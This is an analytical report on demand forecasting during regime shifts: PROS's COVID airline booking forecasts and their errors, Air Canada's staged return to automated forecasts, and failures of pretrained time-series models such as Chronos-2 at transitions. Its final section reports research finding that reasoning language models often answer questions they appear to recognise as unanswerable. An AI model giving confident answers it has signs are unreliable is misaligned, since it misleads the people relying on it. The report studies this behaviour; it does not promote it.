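Airlines rarely share booking data, but about 20 large ones let PROS combine theirs. The data covered some 625 million bookings and grew by about 13.9 million a week, according to PROS's *COVID Task Force 5*. PROS added case numbers from Johns Hopkins University and records of government restrictions from Oxford University. The inputs it calculated from these included the strictness of the rules along each flight route and infection rates adjusted for population density, according to PROS's *COVID Task Force 4*.

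PROS tried linear models and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups past observations by yes-or-no questions, such as whether infections were above a certain level, then predicts the average bookings of the group a new case falls into. A random forest can therefore learn that rising infections matter little until a government closes the border. PROS chose the random forest because it did much better than the linear models on data kept out of training.

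That test was easier than forecasting bookings months ahead. PROS scored the models by correlation, which ignores errors in the overall level. If bookings were 20, 30 and 40 and the model predicted 40, 60 and 80, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was double the actual number. In a conference talk, PROS (2020) described using k-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the parts mix dates, a model can be tested on June after training on May and July.

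### A forecast that depends on another forecast

To predict bookings for April 2021, the model needed that month's infections and restrictions as inputs. Waiting for the real figures would have left airlines no time to plan, so PROS simulated scenarios using epidemic projections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

Government decisions were harder to project, so PROS used IHME's projections of how much people would move around, based on mobile phone data, as a stand-in. This may have worked tolerably for domestic flights but less well for international ones, because people can move freely within a country whose borders are closed.

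PROS admitted that it was turning one hard problem into another, but argued that epidemiologists were the right people to solve the new one. Even so, their errors became part of the booking forecast. The total error has two parts:

forecast − actual = (forecast with projected inputs − forecast with real inputs) + (forecast with real inputs − actual)

Suppose the booking model predicts that bookings will be at 95% of their 2019 level, but they turn out to be at 38%. Given the real infection and restriction data, the model predicts 50%. Of the 57-point error, 45 points came from the projected inputs and 12 from the model itself. Testing the model on past data, with the real inputs, measures only the 12-point error.

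A case projection that is right on average can also produce a wrong bookings forecast. Suppose a government stops domestic flights if daily cases exceed 120 per million, and cases are equally likely to be 50 or 150. The average is 100, so a model given that figure predicts no ban and, say, 95% of normal bookings. If a ban would cut bookings to 15%, the average outcome is 55%. Running the model on both case counts would reveal the risk. PROS recommended simulating several scenarios, but its published regional predictions were single numbers without ranges.

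### What PROS predicted, and what happened

Michael Wu, PROS's chief AI officer, first published the predictions in Business Travel News' *Assessing the Near Term Future of Airline Booking* (2020). They covered roughly February to early May 2021, three to six months after November 7, 2020. PROS measured everything against 2019, so the gains in the table are best read as percentage points of the 2019 level.

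| Type of booking | Predicted change from November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Domestic | Up about 5 points in Europe and 35 in Southeast Asia, to 5% below 2019 |
| International, within a region | Up about 5 points in the Middle East and 25 in North America |
| International, between regions | Up about 10 points in every region |
| First class | Up about 22 points |
| Business and economy class | Up about half as much as first class |
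| Less than a week before travel | Up about 30 points |
| One week to six months before travel | Up 5 to 20 points |
| More than six months before travel | From 15% below 2019 to 3% below |

The boldest prediction was for domestic flights in Southeast Asia, and it was badly wrong. In *Restarting International Air Travel Within ASEAN*, Sobie (2021) estimated that the region's domestic traffic was below 40% of its pre-pandemic level in the first quarter of 2021. The table shows his estimates for the five main markets.

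| Country | Domestic passengers in 2019 | Best month of the recovery | First quarter of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 77 million | 50% (December 2020) | 33% |
| Thailand | 37 million | 80% (November 2020) | 30% |
| Vietnam | 37 million | 100% (November 2020) | 70% |
| Philippines | 30 million | 21% (March 2021) | 18% |
| Malaysia | 28 million | 39% (September 2020) | 10% |

The five markets, weighted by their size in 2019, were at about 34%. Traffic improved in March, when Vietnam returned to normal, but Thailand reached only about 50% and Indonesia slightly less. New waves of infection then cut traffic again in the second quarter.

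PROS's figures imply that Southeast Asian domestic bookings in November were at about 60% of their 2019 level. Assuming they would stay at that level would also have been too optimistic, but by much less than predicting 95%.

The comparison is imprecise because bookings don't always become passengers. When the Philippines simplified its travel rules in late February, advance bookings jumped, but a new wave arrived within weeks and passengers cancelled most of those bookings. A booking forecast could have looked accurate briefly while aircraft stayed empty. Such cancellations are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points across the region.

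PROS had credited customs such as mask wearing with helping Southeast Asian countries control the virus. Airlines were optimistic too. During a fare sale in November 2020, AirAsia's domestic sales in Thailand reached 93% of their pre-pandemic level, according to Manila Bulletin's *Air Asia upbeat about ASEAN recovery* (2020). Sobie writes that airlines in the region began 2021 expecting the improvement of the previous six months to continue.

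The prediction for flights between regions also looks wrong. International traffic worldwide was 85% below normal in December 2020 and 87.8% below in March 2021, according to IATA's *Air Passenger Market Analysis* (2021) and earlier IATA data that Sobie cites. At Southeast Asia's five largest international airports, traffic had been 97% to 98% below normal every month since July, which rules out a 10-point gain.

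PROS was right that domestic travel would recover most. Worldwide, it was 32.3% below its 2019 level in March, and IATA's *Air passenger monthly analysis May 2021* (2021) put it 23.9% below in May. PROS also expected flights between regions to stay ahead of international flights within a region, contrary to the usual view that nearby routes would reopen first. This was narrowly true at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where first-quarter traffic was down 98.3% within Southeast Asia and 97.0% on other international routes.

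Public data can't show whether the predictions about cabins and booking times were right. PROS itself warned that a full recovery in bookings more than six months ahead might only mean that passengers were using free cancellation.

The model relied on IHME to foresee new waves like those that held back Southeast Asian travel, so much of the error may have come from the inputs. PROS could have checked this by rerunning the model with the real 2021 data, but its later posts on the project don't report such a check or any score for the November predictions. In spring 2021, PROS added vaccination rates to the model and used its recovery forecasts to recommend learning rates and exclusion periods. A forecast as wrong as the Southeast Asian one could therefore have led to bad settings in an airline's RM system.

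### Air Canada's test

Air Canada's analysts had been forecasting no-shows by hand, and as passengers returned, the airline had to decide when it could rely on historical data again. Richard Cleaz-Savoyen, its director of revenue optimisation, said forecasts based on historical data first had to be consistent and stable, INFORMS reported. This approach did not require predicting the recovery. Air Canada planned a similar process for its demand forecasts, market by market.

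The airline did not publish its thresholds, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose the historical method forecasts no-show rates of 6%, 19%, 9% and 15% for the same flight in four successive weeks. With 200 bookings, the expected number of no-shows ranges from 12 to 38, which is useless for deciding how many extra tickets to sell. Forecasts of 8%, 9%, 8% and 9% would pass a stability test but could still be wrong. If 15% of passengers fail to turn up, a forecast of 8% misses 14 of the 30 no-shows, so the airline also has to compare the forecasts with results.

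No-shows are a good place to start because the airline can count them when the flight leaves, whatever it had forecast. Demand is harder to test because booking limits can hide it. The forecast for the rebound flight described earlier was far too low, yet it would pass a stability test every week and match recorded sales. A test for demand therefore has to use flights where booking limits did not restrict sales, or estimate how many customers the airline turned away.

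Air Canada also had a machine learning demand forecast running beside its RM system. Garrow and colleagues explain that the software looked for the largest differences between the two forecasts and tried to identify what those flights shared. It might find, for example, that the RM system was underestimating demand for Monday flights two to three weeks before departure. It then recommended an adjustment, and an analyst decided whether to make it. During the pandemic, Air Canada added artificial data representing different levels of recovery to see how much the results changed.

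The airline introduced the tool gradually. *Air Canada*, a promotional profile from Innovations of the World, describes a research stage, a stage to prove that a system delivers the desired results, and a network-wide rollout. The airline was using the demand forecast on 60 routes by August 2020 and planned to use it on 200 by January 2021. The profile mentions good results during the pandemic but gives no error figures.

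### A procedure for handing control back

Air Canada's practice suggests a procedure that other operators could follow, although some steps are inferences and no airline appears to have published the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Run the automated forecast beside the manual one without letting it set fares | Partly documented: Air Canada ran two forecasts together, but analysts could act on both |
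| Check that the automated forecast is consistent and stable | Documented for Air Canada's no-shows |
| Compare the errors of both forecasts over a period fixed in advance | Inferred |
| Restore automated control one market at a time | Documented as Air Canada's plan for demand |
| Keep a condition for withdrawing control | Inferred |

An airline can run several systems at once. Southwest had three in production while replacing its revenue management system, according to StatementDog's transcript of the airline's earnings call, *西南航空 (LUV) 2022 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Southwest called this a technical feat, so a smaller airline might prefer to save the automated forecasts each night and compare them later.

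Fixing the trial period in advance stops a manager from ending it after one good week. The trial's length also limits what it can test. An eight-week trial ends too early to score a forecast made 90 days before departure. In late 2020, when passengers booked about ten days ahead, eight weeks would have covered most bookings but would not have tested the seasonal pattern.

Suppose an airline gets these results after eight weeks.

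| Market | Average manual error | Average automated error | Largest weekly automated error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic leisure | 18% | 12% | 20% | Restore |
| Domestic business | 15% | 24% | 35% | Stay manual |
| International | 25% | 22% | 70% | Stay manual |

The automated forecast is slightly better on average for international routes, but one very bad week makes it too unstable to trust. An airline that looked only at its network-wide average could have returned all three markets to automated forecasting, or none.

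The automated forecast may not need to beat the analysts, because their time costs money. *Demand change detection in airline revenue management* (Wittman et al.) cites an estimate that a 10% forecast error can cost about 1% of revenue. If losses rise in proportion to error, each extra point of error costs about $1,000 a month in a market that earns $1 million a month. An airline that spends $2,000 a month forecasting that market by hand could accept an automated error up to two points higher. This is only a rough guide, since errors cost far more when flights are full.

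Forecasters need a condition for withdrawing control from a model because a market can pass the test for restoring it and then change again. Corporate Travel Community's *Southwest continues to experience ‘fairly typical’ booking patterns for summer 2021* (2021) described the airline's report in June 2021 that summer bookings were following "fairly typical" patterns. On August 11, Southwest told regulators that the Delta variant had slowed late bookings and increased late cancellations, and it cut its revenue expectations for the month. By October, its holiday booking curve was back in line with 2019, Corporate Travel Community's *Southwest* (2021) reported. An airline that permanently restored its old forecasts in June would have been wrong by August, but if it had then abandoned them for good, it would have missed the return to normal.

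The thresholds for restoring and withdrawing the model's control should differ, or a market with errors near a single threshold will keep switching back and forth. An airline might restore control after eight weeks with errors below 15% and withdraw it after two weeks above 30%, or immediately if a border closes. It should also watch for cheap fares selling out early, a sign of hidden demand.

### The surge of 2021 and 2022

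US travel recovered quickly but unevenly. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in July 2021 that domestic leisure travel was fully back to its 2019 level. Garrow and colleagues report that by early September, domestic air travel was 17% below its 2019 level and international travel was 43% below. Some US airlines had record bookings in March 2022, according to *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (Garrow, 2022).

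Airlines added newer sources of data to their forecasts. Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security, and Lufthansa used infections and vaccination rates. Alaska found that searches for "vaccine appointment" rose about a week before bookings did. Air Canada saw a delay of one or two weeks between flight searches and bookings. The software company Sabre reported that adding online shopping data cut its average error in predicting the size of the 250 largest North American markets from 17.7% to 6.3%.

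A week's notice is useful for setting fares when people book late, but it is too short for hiring pilots or planning a summer schedule. Airlines therefore also cancelled flights or changed aircraft much more often one to three days before departure, when they could see actual bookings.

United Airlines relied more heavily on features its revenue management system already had, such as blended forecasts. It also listed top-down forecasting as a tool for the recovery and planned to develop it further. A top-down forecast estimates demand for a whole region, then divides it among flights, so it can draw on regional data when individual flights have too few bookings to forecast from.

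Airlines could not always serve the demand they expected. Southwest planned almost as much capacity for the third quarter of 2021 as in 2019, but had fewer staff available than planned. It missed its punctuality targets and then reduced its planned capacity, according to Southwest Airlines' *3rd Quarter 2021 Financial Results* (2021). Demand also fell short during that summer's COVID surge, which the company estimated reduced its revenue by $300 million.

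The problem continued into 2022. In April, demand was at 132% of its pre-pandemic level in West Palm Beach and 113% in Miami, Garrow reports. From April 1 to 3, US airlines delayed a quarter of their flights and cancelled 6%. For that year's holidays, United built slack into its schedule, flew less at peak times and hired sooner, according to PYMNTS's *United CEO Says Airline Industry Short on People, Planes and Planning*.

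Airlines had also lost experienced people. Nearly 17,000 employees, who had worked at Delta for an average of almost 25 years, left through a voluntary package. Garrow describes a gap in institutional knowledge across the industry and says airlines were using data to train junior staff.

These accounts describe data sources, schedules and staffing. They don't include error figures for the RM forecasts that airlines used during the surge, so they can't show which airline handed control back at the right time.

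### The disruption of 2026

In 2026, the war with Iran closed air corridors and raised fuel prices. ANI's *Airline Profits to Halve in 2026 Due to Fuel Surge* (2026) reports that in June, IATA expected airline profits to fall to $23 billion from $45 billion in 2025, despite record revenue, as jet fuel rose 70% to $152 a barrel. Unlike in 2020, most people could still fly, so airlines mainly needed to know how many would pay higher fares.

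That month, *Those Higher Airfares May Stick Even if Fuel Prices Drop* (Maharishi, 2026) reported that fares had already risen by an average of 20% since the start of the war and that airlines were betting demand would hold. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, was less sure. According to *Under the microscope*, an article by the aviation research firm CAPA, he said he had expected higher fares to deter more passengers than they had so far, and still expected this to happen. United was cutting capacity by 5% for the year, while leaders at Delta and Southwest were confident that bookings would stay strong.

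Demand weakened slightly later in the summer. CAPA's *Airlines are still growing, but the economics of growth are turning sour* reported that worldwide passenger traffic was 0.8% lower in August than a year earlier while capacity was 0.3% higher, which reduced the share of seats filled by 0.9 points to 85.1%. Hong's (2026) *Airlines are trading nearly 23% higher ticket prices for emptier planes* reported that by late October, fares were up nearly 23% and planes were emptier.

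This record consists of executives' expectations and industry totals. There appears to be no public account, as there is for container imports, of how accurate airlines' revenue management forecasts were that year or how often analysts overrode them.

The totals are a poor substitute because they don't show how sensitive passengers were to price. Dividing a 0.8% fall in traffic by a 20% rise in fares suggests that a 10% fare increase loses only 0.4% of passengers. If traffic would otherwise have grown by 5%, the loss is about 2.9%, seven times as large. Some August passengers had bought their tickets before fares rose. An RM system that learned from those bookings could have underestimated how many customers the new fares would drive away.

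## How pretrained forecasting models behave when conditions change

The revenue management systems that failed in 2020 had each learned from one airline's bookings. A pretrained forecasting model learns from many other series, such as electricity use and road traffic, and can then forecast a new series without further training. Two widely used examples are Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. Because these models work from recent values, an airline might hope they would recover from a regime shift faster than a system built on years of the airline's own history.

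### From recent values to a forecast

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a series from its recent values, called the context, which can contain up to 8,192 observations. The software subtracts the context's mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation and compresses extreme results. A neural network with fixed weights then processes the series in short segments and predicts 21 quantiles for each future period, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The software reverses the compression and converts the predictions back into the original units. If a route averages 100 bookings a week with a standard deviation of 10, a week with 120 bookings becomes 2 before compression, and a forecast that equals 1 after the compression is reversed means 110 bookings.

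Unlike PROS's airline forecaster, which updates its stored estimates with each week's bookings, Chronos-2 stores nothing between forecasts. An analyst can therefore mark the crisis weeks as missing, run the forecast, and restore them the next day if the exclusion looks wrong. Someone still has to choose which weeks to exclude, but there is no learning rate to set, because the network infers from the context how much the latest values matter.

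Pretrained forecasting models are accurate in ordinary conditions. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2's error was 47% lower than the error from repeating the last seasonal cycle. A combination of standard statistical methods reduced the error by 20%. Chronos-2's developers reported those figures, but *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Tan Jerome and Simon, 2026) also found good results for three older families of pretrained models. On 16 of 30 datasets, the best of them beat methods fitted to the series itself, however much training data those methods had. On the other 14, the fitted methods caught up, in one case after only 21 observations.

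The comparison's clearest recommendation is to use a pretrained model for seasonal series with fewer than 700 training observations, or about two years of daily data. An airline is in a similar position after a regime shift, when few of its records describe the new market. However, every model in the comparison could use the full earlier history when forecasting. The result doesn't show what happens when most of that history is out of date.

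An airline could also train the model further on its own data, but studies disagree about whether this helps. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that it consistently improved accuracy, while Tan Jerome and Simon found that it rarely helped and made forecasts of short series up to 52% worse. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, further trained TimesFM on one household's electricity use. A model with about one ten-thousandth as many parameters, trained only on that household, did slightly better.

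### Failures that averages hide

Road traffic is a convenient test because it switches abruptly between free flow and congestion. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models older than Chronos-2 (Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai) on speeds recorded by freeway detectors in Los Angeles in 2012 and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. The researchers called a period free-flowing if the speed stayed above 55 mph, congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise.

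The table shows the range across the three models for forecasts up to an hour ahead.

| | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all periods | 5.8 to 6.2 mph | 3.0 to 3.1 mph |
| Average error, transitions | 9.7 to 10.0 mph | 11.0 to 11.3 mph |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval, transitions | 68% to 80% | 55% to 72% |

A 90% interval should contain the actual speed nine times out of ten. In Bay Area transitions, Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained it 54.9% of the time.

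Averages hide this because most periods are easy to forecast. If the error is 1.3 mph in 82% of periods and 11 mph in the other 18%, the average is about 3 mph. Coverage of 90% in the easy periods and 55% in the rest also averages out to 84%, which looks like a minor fault. The detectors in the study were among the most prone to congestion, so an average over a whole road network would probably hide even more.

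The intervals failed mainly because they had the wrong shape. When traffic is close to breaking down, it either keeps moving at about 65 mph or slows to about 15 mph. The models predicted speeds in between, usually 30 to 45 mph, which rarely last. Adjusting the width of the intervals after recent misses raised coverage by at most about three percentage points.

An airline can face similar uncertainty when a border may or may not reopen. Suppose a flight will have either 8 or 40 high-fare customers, with equal probability, and the low fare is $120 and the high fare $300. Holding a seat for the 40th high-fare customer earns $150 on average, which is more than the low fare, so the airline should hold 40 seats. If it instead applies Littlewood's rule to a normal distribution with the same mean (24) and standard deviation (16), it will hold only 28. Selling the other 12 seats to low-fare customers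 then loses an average of $360 a flight compared with holding them.

Part of the low coverage arises because Wang and colleagues identified transitions from the speeds that followed, which no forecaster could know in advance. If traffic breaks down on 4% of mornings, a forecaster can correctly leave breakdowns outside its 90% interval and so miss every one. But a simple lookup of what had followed similar speeds at the same detector covered about 82% of transitions, so the models could have done better. The lookup's average error was more than twice the models' in Los Angeles, though about the same in the Bay Area.

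The researchers then replaced some of each model's predictions with draws from the detector's own history. This raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in Bay Area transitions from 54.9% to 71.2%, but the intervals became roughly 50% to 80% wider. The method also needs a record of earlier transitions, which airlines did not have in March 2020.

### Large shifts that did little harm

Operators often monitor a model by measuring how far its new inputs are from the old ones. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether such measurements identify the changes that damage forecasts. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM on three traffic datasets and compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and detectors in one area with those in another.

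They measured severity mainly with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every reading falls by 50, the distance is 50. The distances in the table are in mph for Los Angeles and the Bay Area and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a city.

| Data | Change | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
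|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | -1.5% | -4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | -28.3% | -35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other detectors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | -51.4% | -48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | -52.9% | -54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other detectors | 3.5 | -19.9% | -20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | -33.7% | -35.2% |
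| San Diego | Other detectors | 92.6 | -26.1% | -25.7% |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the error did not rise. The largest increase, 29% for Chronos-2 on San Diego weekends, occurred with the smallest distance in that city, so an operator who investigated San Diego's largest shifts first would have checked that case last.

Larger distances didn't reliably mean more harm in the study, but nine shifts are too few to show that they mean less. Many of the improvements also came from easier conditions. In San Diego, traffic is lighter off-peak, so the same percentage error means fewer vehicles. Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third there, but its error relative to the traffic rose by 63%. Grouping the detectors differently also reversed one of the San Diego results.

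### Why distance can misjudge harm

Bishi and colleagues explain part of the result with an identity. If x is the context, f(x) is the forecast, a is any positive number and b is any number, then

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b.

The software standardises the context by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so multiplying every value by a positive number a and adding b leaves the standardised series unchanged. The network then makes the same prediction as before, and converting it back to the data's units gives a times the earlier forecast plus b.

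Suppose the model forecasts 120 from bookings of 90, 100 and 110, and the actual number is 110. The table shows what happens if all the values, including the outcome, change in the same way.

| Change | Context | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90, 100, 110 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Halve everything | 45, 50, 55 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Subtract 50 | 40, 50, 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

Subtracting 50 produces a distance of 50, which could set off an alarm, but the error stays at 10. The researchers found that the released models followed the identity almost exactly.

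The identity doesn't fully explain why the distance failed to predict harm, because it still failed when the researchers standardised the data first. One likely reason is that the distance ignores the order of the readings. Bookings of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have the same distribution as bookings of 40, 30, 20 and 10, so the distance between them is zero, although one series is rising and the other is falling.

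In San Diego, Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The order of the days probably mattered, because the model's context covered just 128 hours, or a little over five days. For most of Saturday, the context contained only weekdays and the hours since midnight, while by Sunday it included all of Saturday. A longer context would include earlier weekends, but the fixes that Bishi and colleagues report used only shorter contexts.

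Those repairs mostly failed. Letting Chronos-2 adjust to each new context raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. A plain historical average beat both pretrained models, with an error of 21.6. The researchers got their best result from these three forecasts by using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends, which works because the timing of the change is known in advance.

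Operators should monitor forecast errors, with a method such as CUSUM, as well as the inputs. Running a simple seasonal forecast alongside the pretrained model also helps. If the simple forecast becomes more accurate than the model on some routes, the operator has a warning that a distance measure might not give.

### A lower level and a different curve

If airline demand in 2020 had only fallen by the same proportion at every stage of booking, a pretrained model whose forecasts scale with its inputs would have adjusted correctly. For example, a flight might usually have 30 bookings forty days before departure and finish with 90. If demand halves at every stage, the flight has 15 bookings at that point and finishes with 45. A model that correctly forecast 90 from the old booking curve would forecast 45 from the halved one. A method that adds the usual 60 later bookings to the current count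 would predict 75.

But booking curves also changed shape. If all the passengers book in the last ten days, the curve is still flat at zero forty days before departure, and no choice of a and b turns the old curve into that one. Given only this flat line, a pretrained model would probably extend it and predict an empty flight. Chronos-2 can forecast related series together, so an analyst could include recently departed flights whose curves showed the late bookings. Ansari and colleagues found that sharing information across series helped most when histories were short, but they did not test this on booking curves.

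Even a pure change of level makes forecasting harder at first, because the identity applies only once the whole context is at the new level. Four weeks after bookings fall from 100 to 20, a one-year context contains 48 weeks at the old level and 4 at the new one. The network, like any other forecasting method, has to predict whether the fall will last. Cutting the context to four weeks removes the old level but also removes the seasonal pattern. In San Diego, cutting the context from 128 hours to 24 more than doubled the weekday error of both models. PROS's customers faced much the same trade-off between the accuracy of next week's forecast and that of next year's.

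### Detecting a change from the context

A neural network can learn to make this judgement. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in Chronos-2, on artificial sequences in which the relationship between two variables changed once. It compared their results with those of the best possible method when the date of the change is unknown. That method makes a separate forecast for each possible date, then weights the forecasts by how well each date fits the data so far.

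The transformers came close to this ideal, but their error still jumped at the change, and they needed several more observations to recover. A transformer that was given the date of the change in advance stopped relying on the old relationship at once. Its error rose to only roughly a tenth of the others' level, though it still had to learn the new relationship from scratch. The researchers also proved that a transformer can approximate the ideal method as closely as desired when the relationship is linear and changes once, but the proof doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce such a network.

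Giving a pretrained model information about real changes improved its forecasts in two tests. In the first, which used disease data from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, the model received a number showing how far each observation was from a known policy change. This cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, and the benefit faded as new data came in. In the second, adding the distance to the nearest US central bank announcement reduced errors in forecasts of interest rates and share prices.

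The Thai test was favourable because every version of the model had information on whether the policy would push cases up or down, as well as examples of earlier policy changes. An airline could use the method for a border reopening if it knew the date and had records of similar reopenings, but in March 2020 it would have had neither the date nor the examples.

Chronos-2 can already take known future events as inputs. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) show its forecasts for a shop that closed for a long period. Given a variable that recorded whether the shop was open, the model predicted the closure and the reopening with narrow intervals. Without that variable, the intervals were much wider. When the researchers specified a promotion that never ended, which had not happened in the shop's history, the model predicted high sales and its intervals widened considerably. The developers chose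 these examples, so they don't show how often the intervals widen when they should. A wider interval is also the only warning a user gets, because the model always returns a forecast, whereas a language model can decline to answer.

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) reports a more controlled test of Chronos-2 and TimesFM, using generated series that alternated between steady rises and falls of fixed length. Each model saw 200 steps and forecast the next 200. TimesFM lost the pattern when reversals were 25 or more steps apart, and Chronos-2 when they were 50 or more steps apart. At 50 steps, the context contained only three reversals, which may have been too few examples for the models, and airlines in 2020 had even fewer.

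The researchers also concluded that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly each value resembles the one before. The evidence for this is weaker because they compared smooth forecasts with noisy data, and a good average forecast should be smoother than the data it predicts. They argue more convincingly that if many organisations rely on one model, its mistakes affect all of them at once.

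### Why a backtest on 2020 can mislead

One way to test how a pretrained model would have handled the pandemic is to give it data up to March 2020 and compare its forecasts with what happened. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, a 2025 study of economic growth forecasts, ran a similar test and found that several pretrained models remained "broadly resilient" through the pandemic, with small but systematic errors afterwards. Such tests are less reliable for models released years after 2020, because those models may already have learned from that year's data.

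*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that training data can leak information about a test. The training data can include the test series itself, or a different series that the same event affected. In the paper's example, a model is trained on Germany's DAX share index during the COVID-19 crash and then tested on forecasting the American S&P 500 over the same weeks. Even though the model was not trained on the S&P 500, its training data included the crash's effect on share prices.

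An airline's private bookings are probably not in any public training set, so the second kind of leakage is the greater concern. Many series fell suddenly in the pandemic and then partly recovered. A model trained on many such series may predict the recovery well in a backtest, but a forecaster in April 2020 had no such examples, and the next shock may follow a different path.

It is hard to find test data that pretrained forecasting models have not already seen. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, recommends testing a model only on dates after its training data end, which rules out 2020 for most current models. The fuel shock of 2026 would be a fair test for a model released in 2025, but most people could still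 fly that year, so it would reveal little about how the model handles a collapse in travel.

Leakage does not always have a large effect. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared rain gauges whose records were in the training data of the first Chronos models with nearby gauges whose records were not. Training on a gauge's own record reduced the models' prediction loss by less than about 5% to 6%, if at all. But this limit doesn't cover what a model learns from other instruments that recorded the same storms, just as a model could learn about the pandemic from series other than the one it forecasts.

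In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models and counted how many exposures it took to improve the forecasts. TimesFM was the only model family that clearly benefited from near-copies and blends as well as exact copies, after 20 to 40 exposures. A pandemic-shaped fall could easily appear more often than that in a large collection of series, but the researchers did not test one.

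A model trained only on artificial series would be a better candidate for a 2020 backtest, because it could not have learned the path of the recovery from actual records. Ansari and colleagues trained a version of Chronos-2 this way, and it did only slightly worse than the full model on two of three benchmarks. However, its designers knew about the pandemic when they chose what kinds of series to generate.

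### From road traffic to airlines and freight

None of these studies tested how a general pretrained model handles a regime shift in airline bookings or freight. The closest work is *TripCast* (2024), which pretrained a model specifically for trip data. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) used TimesFM to estimate how much people would have travelled without New York's congestion charge. The researchers warned that TimesFM's raw forecasts could be consistently too high or too low for particular routes or stations, and its intervals too wide or too narrow.

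Results from road traffic may not carry over to airlines. Weekends and rush hours return on a known schedule, so they are not regime shifts in the sense of lasting changes. A traffic model can learn from thousands of earlier transitions, and it forecasts only one to three hours ahead. An airline in 2020 was selling seats months ahead and had no earlier pandemic in its records. Traffic detectors also count every passing vehicle, whereas booking records miss hidden demand, so a pretrained model would underestimate demand for the rebound flight, just as the airline's own system did.

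Freight is closer to traffic in that port counts don't depend on the forecast. But the Global Port Tracker publishes one figure a month, so even ten years of history gives a model only 120 observations. In November 2020, a pretrained model, like the human forecasters, would have had to use four months of strong imports to predict whether the surge would last.

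## Whether language models recognise unfamiliar conditions

Unlike pretrained forecasting models, language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can reply that they don't know, look something up or ask a person. This helps only if they do it at the right times. Researchers have tested whether they do, using obscure facts, recent events and incomplete instructions.

### What counts as unfamiliar

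A general language model's training text covers so many subjects that it is hard to say what is out of distribution for it. The clearest case is an event after the training data end, such as a border closure in 2025 for a model whose data stop in September 2024. Rare tasks also qualify, such as applying the baggage rules of a tiny airline that few people have written about.

A request can also look familiar when the facts behind it have changed. Passengers asked in both 2019 and 2020 what it would cost to change a ticket, often in the same words, but in 2020 many airlines waived their change fees. Nothing in the question would show a model trained on text from 2019 that the fees had changed, so it would probably give the old answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests how recent models' knowledge is, warns that a model giving health advice could likewise rely on outdated medical knowledge.

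*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall from confabulation. After an airline changes its chief executive, a model is recalling a stale fact if it names the previous one and confabulating if it names someone who never held the job. A 2019 demand forecast still in use in April 2020 was closer to stale recall.

Recognising that an input is unusual is different from recognising that the answer is unreliable. A model can work out the weekday of July 4, 2031, even though the date is in the future. The question about change fees looks ordinary but gets a wrong answer. A model that recognises either problem still has to act on it by declining to answer, stating low confidence or asking someone.

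Language models often fail to decline a question they can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable but often answered it anyway.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used 8,220 of its prompts, a question may be unanswerable because it omits necessary information, rests on a false premise, is ambiguous or subjective, or has no known answer. Another category covers questions whose answers have changed since training, and it is the only one that resembles a regime shift. About 55% of the prompts are answerable, so a model can't score well by declining everything.

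### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The model has no documents or search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm then calculates

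hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gave a wrong answer on the remaining questions.

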